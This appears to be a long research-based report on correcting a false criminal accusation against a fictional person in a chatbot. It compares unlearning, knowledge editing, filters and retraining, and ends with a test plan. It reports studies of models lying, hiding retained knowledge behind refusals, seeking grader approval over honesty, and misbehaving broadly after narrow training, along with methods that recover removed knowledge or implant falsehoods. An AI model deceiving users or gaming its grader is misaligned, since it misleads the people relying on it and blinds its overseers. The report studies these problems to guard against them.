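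The test in the last row of the table needs only the model's output probabilities, and it detected every unlearned model. A model that was never trained on information about a person has no basis for rating Lisbon a less likely birthplace than Oslo. If an unlearned model gives Lisbon an unusually low probability for the people it once learned were born there, it must still associate them with Lisbon in some way.

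In GPT-2, the absent version gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the average was −33 or lower, which is less than 1 in 100 trillion. Part of the drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probabilities for people the model had never learned about. But the probabilities for the forgotten people's cities fell further in every unlearned model.

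The test needs some adapting for Veldt, because "convicted" should also be improbable after a real repair, which replaces it with "whistleblower". An operator could compare "convicted" with other false completions, such as "acquitted" or "pardoned". If "convicted" is far less probable than these, the model may still be avoiding a claim it has stored. This would only be a hint, because Kaleem did not test facts that had a replacement.

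### New wordings and other languages

Kaleem's paraphrase test counted only whether the most probable city was the right one, and a stricter score can detect more retained knowledge. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, produced 820 unlearned versions, and measured how probable the facts remained in wordings that the training had never used. Among the versions made with NPO and similar methods, which train on example texts, 77–87% retained the facts. Methods that alter the weights more directly, such as by subtracting the change caused by learning, worked better across wordings but damaged other knowledge.

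Many researchers judge unlearning by testing, on the wordings used in training, how closely a model matches one retrained without the data. Yang and Yeung found that models could pass this test and still have a loss on new wordings 2.82 nats (natural-log units) below the level for facts they had never learned. The lower loss means that the forgotten facts were still too probable, although Kaleem cites the figure as another case of an unnaturally low probability.

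Low probabilities don't prove that knowledge has been removed either. Yang and Yeung took models with their knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the score of each word in the answers meant to be forgotten. This works much like a blocklist, yet it passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

These experiments used English, so they provide less evidence about other languages. Models often fail to carry a fact from one language to another, so unlearning in English could plausibly leave the accusation intact in the language of the original news reports.

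### What the hidden layers still encode

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied somewhat larger models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a decoder to generate an answer directly from that layer's activations. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, one model answered 2004, but the decoder for a late layer gave the correct year, 2005.

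The researchers repeated this with invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology. The decoders generally recovered more than the models' own answers revealed. RMU had done well on the biology questions when other researchers tested it with simple probes, but the decoders still recovered substantial information.

They also prove that a model can hold any amount of information internally without it affecting the output. In its last step, a model turns its activations into a score for every possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if the activations encode "Veldt was convicted" in a way that raises all the scores equally, the output contains no trace of it. The proof shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that unlearning usually works this way.

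The researchers trained the decoders on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest, so the decoders may have relearned some of the material in training instead of reading it out of the model. Comparing them with decoders for a model that had never seen the material, as in Kaleem's experiment, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### One mask that reverses many edits

Edits raise the same question, since a model edited to call Veldt a whistleblower may still store the old claim. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, which insert a fact by changing matrices in the middle layers. The edits in the study came from CounterFact and replaced true answers with false ones.

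For each model and method, the researchers trained a single mask, which sets chosen positions in an edited matrix to zero. The training looked for positions that made the original answers more probable than the new ones across 3,000 edits, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other behavior close to the original. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts:

| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed |
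|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

"Reversed" means that the original answer became more probable than the new one. By a stricter standard, the model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60–78% of cases. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer.

A single mask worked even on facts it was never trained to restore, which should not have happened if each edit had overwritten its own fact. Holmov and colleagues found that edits instead make the edited layer produce an unusually strong signal. Attention in later layers gives this signal too much weight, which drowns out the old fact. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

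This would help explain why edits often fail to change related answers, since a question that doesn't name Veldt might not trigger the strong signal. But the mask experiment tested only direct prompts, and it didn't cover AlphaEdit.

### When the old answer is already in the conversation

Users can easily mention the old answer to a chatbot, though they can't apply a mask to its weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" for edits that pass the usual tests but fail when the prompt brings up the old answer. Before asking about an edited fact, they inserted an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, repeated the old answer several times, or asked a question containing it. An employer who types "Wasn't Nora Veldt convicted of bribery?" does much the same thing unintentionally.

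Llama 3 8B Instruct edited with AlphaEdit gave the old answer in 73% of cases after the encyclopedia summary and 35% after the question. With ROME, the figures were 55% and 38%. These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the edit had already reverted under at least one of three editing methods.

Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to particular attention components in the later layers. Switching these off after ROME edits lowered the probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new one from 16% to 21%. They conclude that these components encode the old knowledge. But Jeripity Venkata's tests with false sentences showed that models also copy claims from their context that they never stored, so some of the reversions may not come from the weights. Veldt would suffer the same harm either way, so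 the operator should test the chatbot with the accusation already in the conversation.

### Later finetuning

Finetuning on an unrelated subject can undo a correction. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of models, edits and finetuning. In one combination, lightweight finetuning reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 from 93% to 50%. On average across three models, finetuning all the weights removed 38% of editing performance, and two lighter methods removed 29–30%.

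AlphaEdit was more fragile than MEMIT. After 100 edits to Llama 2, the same light finetuning lowered AlphaEdit by 35 percentage points and MEMIT by 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is AlphaEdit's main strength, writing new facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, because later training can change those directions without affecting the training's own results.

The old answer often doesn't return when an edit fails. In one example, a model was edited to say that a man worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after finetuning it said London. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) reports the same pattern in a study of 50 edits. Wen and Zhang used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99%. After two training passes over unrelated web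 text, its top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google, and did not include the true answer, Microsoft.

Facts from the original training held up much better. About 80% survived the editing, and finetuning hardly changed that share. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns such facts from many different phrasings, whereas an edit relies on one phrasing or a few layers. If so, a correction learned from varied synthetic documents might last longer than an edit, but they did not test this.

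Wen and Zhang take the rarity of the original answer as a sign that ROME erases old knowledge well. But the mask experiment, using the same model and method, brought the original answer back in most cases. It more likely returns so rarely in their tests because ordinary finetuning doesn't happen to revive it. Their result is still the better guide to what users will see. A chatbot that loses its correction might call Veldt a prosecutor or a defense witness. A check for only "convicted" would miss these errors, so the operator needs to check that the chatbot still gives the true account.

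It is unclear whether leaving the edited layers out of finetuning helps edits survive. Wen and Zhang finetuned only the last few layers of GPT-2 XL, far from the edit, and edits survived about as well as ordinary facts. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with AlphaEdit in Llama 2. After 100 edits, finetuning all the layers left the edits' success rate at 98%, but finetuning only the unedited layers reduced it to 72%. They think training fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

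### Training on the removed material

Forgotten material can return quickly when someone trains the model on a small part of it. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this with news articles, scoring from 0 to 100 how much of the correct text a model produced:

| Test | Original model | After NPO | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the articles word for word | 56.3 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
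| Answering questions about them | 63.7 | 41.3 | 50.1 |

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a model retrained without the articles scores about 20 on the first test and 33 on the second. NPO's 0.3 is therefore unnaturally low, like the probabilities of the forgotten cities, while its 41.3 is too high. The model stopped reproducing the articles but could still answer many questions about them. An operator who unlearns the text of a false newspaper report might find that the chatbot no longer quotes the report but still calls Veldt a convict.

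Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed a method that trains the model to defeat the decoders they used on its hidden layers. It reduced the word-for-word score after retraining to 26.8, but the score for questions was still 45.3.

Researchers usually treat relearning as an attack, but in Veldt's case it seems more likely to happen by accident. If the false report is still on the web, the next round of training on web text may include it, and the model could learn it again faster than it did the first time.

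### Compressed weights

Companies often compress a model before deploying it because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values, 16 for four-bit storage and 256 for eight-bit. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that four-bit quantization can restore text that a model had unlearned, while eight-bit quantization does not.

Rounding can cancel a small change to a weight. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. If the available values are 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change disappears. If the available values are 16 times closer together, the numbers round to about 0.319 and 0.338, and most of the change survives. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) conclude that typical unlearning updates are too small to survive coarse rounding.

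That can't be the whole explanation. If unlearning moves thousands of weights by 0.02 each, about a fifth of them will cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) argues that the real cause is often the unlearning software. Some public programs, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, store the weights in a 16-bit format during training. Many training steps are too small for this format to record, so 83–95% of the trained weights never change, and the few recorded changes are easier to lose in rounding. If this is right, an operator can avoid much of the problem by storing the weights more precisely during unlearning.

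Newer methods hold up better under quantization. After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, four-bit quantization raised the model's score on questions about the news articles from about 19 to 29, still below the 35 scored by a retrained model compressed the same way. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at four or eight bits. All these results concern unlearning, so they don't show whether an edit about Veldt would survive compression. The operator should test the compressed model that users will get as well as the full one.

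### From true facts to a false accusation

Most of these experiments try to remove or replace true facts that the model had learned well. Wen and Zhang even selected facts the model was confident about. Many texts support such facts, which may be why they are so hard to remove. A false report about an obscure official probably has much less support, so it may be less likely to return. The invented birth cities are a closer match because they are arbitrary claims about unknown people that nothing else in the training text supports or contradicts. If the chatbot learned the accusation from a report, suppression could therefore look as convincing as it did in Kaleem's test.

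Direct evidence about falsehoods is scarce. Mishra and Mehreen included a set of misinformation from Twitter in their quantization tests. Across all their tests, almost all the forgotten material came back at four bits when models had been unlearned with existing methods, while their own method kept it suppressed. But the misinformation test involved classifying tweets, which is quite different from answering questions about a person.

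If the model was guessing about Veldt, even perfect unlearning may not help. Yang and Yeung found a similar problem with a benchmark of invented authors. A model retrained without some of the authors still assigned fairly high probability to the facts about them, with a loss of 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for unfamiliar facts, because it could infer much of the missing material from the style of what remained. Similarly, a chatbot never trained on the false report could guess "convicted" from other reports about bribery, so the operator would still have to supply the true account.

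Who holds the weights also affects how much these results matter to Veldt. If the chatbot's operator keeps them private, outsiders can't apply masks or train decoders, and the main risks are ordinary questions and the operator's own updates. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can finetune or compress a copy, and Veldt and the developer may never learn that the correction has failed in that copy.

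## What suppression costs in honesty and oversight

A block that never failed would keep users from seeing the accusation against Nora Veldt, but the model might still believe it. A gap between what a model says and what it believes can make the model dishonest and hide its faults from the people responsible for it.

### Accuracy and honesty

A model is accurate when what it says is true, and honest when it says what it holds. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and aims to make someone accept it as true. On these definitions, a model can be accurate and dishonest at once:

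| What the model holds | What it says | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldt was convicted | "She was convicted of bribery" | No | Yes |
| Veldt was convicted | "She reported the bribery" | Yes | No |
| Veldt was convicted | "I can't discuss her" | Makes no claim | Not a lie |
| Veldt reported the bribery | "She reported the bribery" | Yes | Yes |

The model in the first row is honest but still falsely accuses Veldt, because its belief about her is wrong. Training that changes only the statement moves the model to the second row, where its statement about her is correct but no longer matches its belief. Only repairing the belief moves the model to the last row, where its statement is both correct and honest.

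Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 test cases that give a model a reason to say something false. They also asked about the same facts neutrally and took consistent answers as the model's belief. None of the leading models of early 2025 was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, and the models lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Newer models may well score differently, but the result shows that a gain in accuracy is no evidence of a gain in honesty.

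A filter can raise a chatbot's measured accuracy without changing any of its beliefs. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about whistleblowers and gets 20 wrong because it has 20 false beliefs. If a filter withholds 15 of the wrong answers, accuracy among the answers users see rises from 80% to 94% (80 of 85), but the chatbot still has all 20 false beliefs.

The MASK method would not reliably expose this. It treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, but an operator would train the model to answer neutral questions about Veldt differently. For yes-or-no claims, Ren and colleagues added two indirect questions as a check, and these might catch a superficial correction.

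### When "I don't know" is untrue

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods for honesty. They count a model as dishonest about removed material if it confidently reconstructs the material, invents a substitute, or declines once and then answers a follow-up. None of the methods met their standards. When they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU invented a description of it, and one unlearned with NPO produced repetitive nonsense. A chatbot that invents substitutes could accuse Veldt of a different crime instead.

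Another method trained a model to say "I don't know". The model often did so, but it still got many multiple-choice questions on the same material right. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge. To see whether a refusal lasts, they ask a second time and calculate

stable refusal rate = share declined at first × share of those declined again

A model that declines 80% of questions but gives way on half of them when asked again scores only 40%.

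The researchers also added "I don't know" as an option in multiple-choice questions. Models that had undergone unlearning with NPO and similar methods often chose it as long as it stayed in the same place. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell toward chance. The models had mostly been choosing a position on the list, so an operator would have been wrong to count those choices as admissions of ignorance.

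### What politically censored models still know

The largest real example of models trained to withhold facts comes from China, where developers must restrict political content. This is the reverse of Veldt's case, because these models have learned true claims but output false ones or give no answer.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

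Some of these failures could come from ignorance, because censorship also removes facts from the Chinese text that developers train on. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that companies also restrict their models deliberately. Their study is observational, so it can't prove this.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, have better evidence that the model still has the suppressed knowledge. They asked two Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 90 questions on censored subjects and compared the answers with a list of more than 1,500 facts. In ten attempts at each question, the smaller model supplied 26% of the facts. After finetuning on examples of honest behavior, it supplied 73%. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already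 have held the additional facts.

Simpler methods worked too, including putting 16 unrelated questions and truthful answers in the prompt. The models could also recognize many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. But no method removed every false answer. The researchers also favored questions that sometimes got true answers, so the results don't show how much knowledge a censored model typically retains.

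Whether a model answers a sensitive question can depend on the language. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Removing censorship also doesn't always recover a model's knowledge. Frank tried to remove it by deleting the part of the activations that marks a question as politically sensitive. Three other models then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, though only slightly more often than before. Qwen3-8B named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of the Tiananmen Square protests.

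These findings should worry an operator who has only suppressed the claim about Veldt. If general honesty training can make a model state truths it was hiding, it might also make the model state a suppressed falsehood it believes. In Casademunt and colleagues' experiments, even finetuning on ordinary chat data made answers more truthful, perhaps because it weakened the censorship. No one seems to have tried this with a suppressed falsehood.

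### Losing a warning sign

The false answer about Veldt may come from a wider fault. If the model tends to identify anyone named in a bribery report as the accused, it will probably misidentify other whistleblowers too. Engineers have a reason to look for that pattern while the error is visible. Once a block stops the error, the complaint looks settled, and the other whistleblowers have to discover the problem themselves.

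Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that narrow training can cause, provides evidence that fixes can hide a deeper fault. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested common remedies, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and training further on harmless data afterwards. The treated models could pass standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad training data.

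Choosing the wrong measure can have the same effect. Frank scored Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. The model from April 2025 refused four of them, and two models from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the score for repeating the Communist Party's version of events rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5. Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that censorship had ended. The scores came from an automated judge and a small set of questions, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact values.

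Censorship can also be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, included 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government. It found that political censorship explained part of the apparent caution of models from two Chinese labs.

Applying this to Veldt is an extrapolation, because none of these studies blocked a false claim about a person and then checked whether engineers missed a related fault. If one garbled news report caused the error, there may be no wider fault to miss. An operator can also avoid much of this risk by asking the model about other whistleblowers before closing the complaint.

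### Acting on a claim the model doesn't state

A chatbot could describe Veldt correctly and still rank her last among job applicants. This objection has the most direct support from experiments on facts. When Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit to implant claims, the edited models rarely applied them in related tasks. Those claims were false and the edits were meant to change the model's belief, but the result shows that an edit can change a model's answers about a fact without changing its other work.

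A model can also learn to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to write replies that fit a female user and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Because they trained this behavior deliberately, the experiment shows that it is possible, but not that it often arises by accident.

Research suggests that social bias can arise without anyone intending it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed significant bias in only 1 of 12 cases when researchers asked it directly. When it played people from different groups and chose what they would do, its choices differed significantly by group in 11 of 12 cases. The average gap between groups rose from 0.083 to 0.549, where 0 means no difference. Some of that gap may reflect how the model imagines people behave rather than how it would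 treat them, so the gap is an imperfect guide to bias in the model's hiring advice.

Training that removes open bias may make hidden bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after alignment training. Afterwards, the models seemed unbiased when asked directly but made more stereotyped word associations. In ambiguous contexts, their early layers no longer represented race, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. Strengthening the models' representation of race reduced the bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary, concludes that such training changes what models say, but the underlying association continues to drive their decisions.

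A model learns bias against a group from an enormous amount of text, whereas its claim about Veldt may come from one report or a guess, so the bias studies are only an analogy. The editing results are enough to justify testing the hiring advice separately from the answer to "Who is Nora Veldt?"

### Learning to please the grader

An operator could reward the model whenever grading software finds no accusation against Veldt in its answers. The model might then learn the true account or learn what the software accepts, and it would earn the same score either way.

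*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell such models apart. The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads about a grader's preference in a prompt may recognize that it is being tested.

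Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The models broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
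| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Training a different model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, increasing the average shift from 33 to 86 points.

None of this concerns factual corrections. A few hundred examples about Veldt are also far less training than the run that produced o3, so they probably wouldn't create such a tendency. The greater risk is that a model already has the tendency. It might treat the correction as a rule for situations that look graded, and return to the accusation in one that doesn't, such as sorting job applications overnight. That is speculation, but it is a reason to test the model on realistic tasks as well as quiz questions.

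*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human preferences made model outputs more indifferent to truth, though the models trained for that comparison were small and are now old.

### Spread to unrelated behavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

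A correction about Veldt involves no bad advice, so these experiments are a poor match. A closer match is the work of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who also trained models on harmless falsehoods. They sorted wrong answers in math, trivia, cooking and sports into five levels, from mildest to worst. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst. In math, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The trained models gave wrong answers, but in multiple-choice tests they still assigned higher probability to the right ones. In all four subjects, the less a model believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

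Checking the training data in advance may not help. In the experiments that changed a single fact, a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the texts, though it flagged most of the openly harmful advice used for comparison.

In Veldt's case, the risk arises mainly if the model has learned that she was convicted, since a model that is only guessing has little belief to contradict. Training the model to decline is a different case, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they have not tested censorship.

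Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that both the effect and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, but when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers, this rapid recovery largely disappeared. An operator therefore can't assume that a narrow correction will cause broad damage, or that a little more training would undo it.

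### The defense of suppression

A model that openly declines to answer is not lying, and Ren and colleagues record evasive answers separately from lies. But the refusal must be worded truthfully. "I can't discuss her" is true if the operator has set such a rule. "I don't have reliable information about her" is also true of a model that has stored only a false report. "I have never heard of her" would be false. Even a truthful refusal withholds something and so could deceive by omission, which the MASK test deliberately excludes. Telling users that the operator is withholding a disputed statement addresses most of this concern.

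An external filter also doesn't train the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, notes that suppression can act on the prompt, the activations or the output instead of changing the weights. Because a filter leaves the weights unchanged, it can't teach the model to please a grader or cause misbehavior to spread, but it can still hide a warning sign. An operator who later uses the filter's verdicts as training rewards would again be teaching the model to please a grader.

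The last argument for suppression is that some outputs must be stopped quickly. No theoretical worry about a model's honesty would justify letting it repeat the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen until a tested repair was ready. But blocking the answer doesn't remove the need for that repair.

Together, these replies make a fairly good case for an open, temporary filter, but a much weaker one for training that changes the model's statement without changing its belief. Such training is also harder to recognize as suppression, because the chatbot gives a correct answer.

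### The same tools can implant falsehoods

Repair has its own risks, because operators can use the ROME formula or synthetic documents to implant false claims as well as true ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of knowledge editing, collects experiments in which researchers used editing to spread misinformation. One implanted claim was that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. In another experiment, edited models passed false claims on to unedited ones in conversation, and longer conversations made this more successful.

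A government could use these tools to enforce an official version of events. According to Pan and Xu, China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a public service that could influence opinion. They must also prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining their models.

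Much of this censorship now seems to be suppression, which is why Casademunt and colleagues could still extract the hidden facts. Training that changed the models' beliefs would leave outsiders much less to find. The leftover knowledge that makes suppression unreliable for Veldt is useful to anyone investigating censorship. Users can also infer from a refusal that something is missing, but they get no such hint from a model that sincerely repeats the official version.

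### Who decides what is true

Nora Feldt, the official who really was convicted, could send the operator the same complaint as Veldt. If the operator believes her and adds a filter, users lose a true statement. If the operator retrains the model instead, users will receive the false claim that a convicted official was a whistleblower, possibly with arguments for it when they object. Retraining the model because of a false complaint does more harm than adding a filter, and is harder to reverse. An operator should ask for stronger evidence before changing a model's belief than before hiding a sentence for a month.

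Court records can settle the difference between Veldt and Feldt, but not a pending trial, a disputed massacre or a medical question on which specialists disagree. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", separates two kinds of request often given that name. A request to delete particular training data has an objective standard, because in principle a developer can compare the result with a model retrained without the data. A request to stop a model from producing certain content depends on subjective choices about what it should say. Writing a replacement account involves even more of those choices.

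Loose terms make the choices harder to supervise. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and output suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about which legal requirements these methods can meet. A company that tells a regulator it has "unlearned" the accusation against Veldt might have deleted the report, taught the model to decline to answer, or trained it on a new account. The regulator needs to know which of these the company did and, if there is a new account, who approved it.

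For a disputed claim, it may be better not to give the model a settled belief. Retrieval grounding can show users both accounts with their sources, so anyone who objects can see what to challenge. Users have no easy way to find out who chose a belief that was trained into the weights.

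## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

An operator that receives Nora Veldt's complaint should record the falsehood, find its cause, contain it, choose a lasting remedy, test that remedy, release it, and retest after every later change to the system. Recording has to come first because a block can hide the evidence the operator needs to find the cause.

### Recording the complaint

The operator should save the whole conversation verbatim, along with the date, language, app and model version. If search was on, it should also save the cited pages, since they may change. It also needs evidence of what actually happened, which in this case is the court records.

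Developers ask complainants for much of this. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. Anthropic asks for the prompt, the response and any web addresses it referred to. OpenAI judges accuracy from what the complainant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It does give weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions, so Veldt should attach the judgment.

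OpenAI's procedure keeps information out of ChatGPT's answers, which may be only suppression. OpenAI also lets people request a correction, according to its privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. In its own policy, also quoted there, Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data but warns that this may not always be possible. Neither company's instructions cover retesting or what happens if the falsehood returns.

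According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, completed 75,560 at least in part, and responded in less than 72 hours on average. These figures cover all kinds of personal data, don't count false answers separately, and don't show whether any correction lasted.

Poor records can weaken a complainant's case. Judge Adams did not know which false statements, if any, Robby Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department had listed. Starbuck will need stronger evidence later in the case. Google's handling of his complaint also seems to have depended heavily on one employee, who wrote to him in February 2024 that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. An operator should give each complaint a case number and assign it to a team.

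### Finding the origin and containing the claim

The operator should run the diagnostic tests that use the live app before adding a block. For an accusation as serious as Veldt's, an operator might spend an hour on these tests, then block the claim and continue testing on a private copy without the block.

A business that uses a model through an API needs its own block, because the developer's block may cover only the consumer app, as ChatGPT's name filter did.

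### Comparing the remedies

The times below are rough estimates for one complaint and include basic testing.

| Remedy | Speed | Access needed | Spread to other wordings | Main side effects | How to undo it | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Minutes | App software | Listed words only | Blocks true statements and namesakes | Delete the entry | An error or a notice |
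| Output classifier | Hours | App software | Most rewordings, but not advice based on the claim | Blocks some harmless answers | Switch it off | A notice |
| System prompt instruction | Minutes | Prompt | Often good, but can fail under pressure | Puts the accusation in the prompt | Delete the line | Whatever the model writes instead |
| Store of corrections | Hours | Prompt and search software | Good if the search finds the entry | Can change answers about namesakes | Delete the entry | The true account and its source |
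| Training to decline | Days | Weights or a finetuning service | Fairly good for short questions | Loses some correct answers | Restore the old weights | That the model can't answer or doesn't know |
| Knowledge editing | A day or more | Weights | Fair for rewordings, poor for consequences | Disturbs related facts | Restore the old weights | The new account, without a source |
| Synthetic documents | Days to weeks | Weights or a finetuning service | Good, including indirect tasks | Can add invented details | Restore the old weights | The new account, without a source |
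| Unlearning | Days to weeks | Weights | Often incomplete | Can damage other abilities | Restore the old weights | Possibly an invented substitute |

A change to the weights becomes harder to undo over time, because restoring the old weights also removes every later change. Loading LoRA weights separately avoids this, because the operator can remove them without changing the other weights.

### How the choice changes for Veldt

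The best remedy depends on where the falsehood came from and who has to act. For example, the chatbot's developer might control the model's weights, while a recruitment company uses the same model through an API to help employers screen applicants.

**The model learned the claim from a false report.** The developer should start with the store of corrections and use synthetic documents as the lasting remedy, because these have the best evidence of carrying over to indirect tasks. It should also remove the report from its next model's training data. An edit may be enough if the chatbot only answers short questions about Veldt, but not if it also gives hiring advice.

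The recruitment company can't overwrite the claim, but it may not need to. Its software can replace each applicant's name with a number before the model reads the application, so that "Veldt" never triggers the association. This could still fail if her application describes the bribery case, so the company should also insert her entry from a store of corrections. It should report the falsehood to the developer as well. The company could also finetune the model through the API, but it would have to repeat this for each new model.

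**The model made the claim up**, so there is no stored accusation to unlearn. The developer could use synthetic documents to teach the model about Veldt, but not about everyone it might falsely accuse. Training the model to abstain when asked about people it knows little about would protect many of them at once. That training may fail if Veldt's name is familiar to the model, so she should still have an entry in the store.

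The recruitment company can require a source for any claim about an applicant's criminal record, and have its software remove any claim without one. If it doesn't need such claims, it can tell the model to use only the application documents.

**The system combined sources about different people.** The developer should fix the search and leave the model's weights unchanged. The developer's software can use employers, towns and dates to separate pages about Veldt from pages about other people with her name, then check each claim in the answer against the cited pages.

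If the recruitment company runs its own search, it can do the same. If it uses the developer's search tool, it may see only the finished answer and its citations. It can still check the answer against the citations, or switch the tool off and supply its own documents.

When the cause is still unclear, a store of corrections is the best place to start. It can help with all three causes, works with API access and is easy to undo.

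### Building the test set

The test questions should cover both the ways the accusation could still harm Veldt and the people a correction could harm by mistake.

| Group | Example | A pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | "Who is Nora Veldt?" | The true account |
| Paraphrases | "What part did Nora Veldt play in the port scandal?" | The true account |
| Other languages | The same questions in the language of the trial coverage | The true account |
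| Indirect tasks | "Rank these five applicants," with Veldt among them | Her rank doesn't depend on her name |
| Challenges | "I read that she went to prison. Are you sure?" | The model keeps to the true account |
| Namesakes | "Was Nora Feldt convicted of bribery?" | "Yes," because she was |
| Unrelated controls | "When did the port open?" | No loss of accuracy |

For the indirect tasks, a tester can submit the same application many times, half under Veldt's name and half under invented ones. If her average rank is lower, the model may still be using the accusation without mentioning it.

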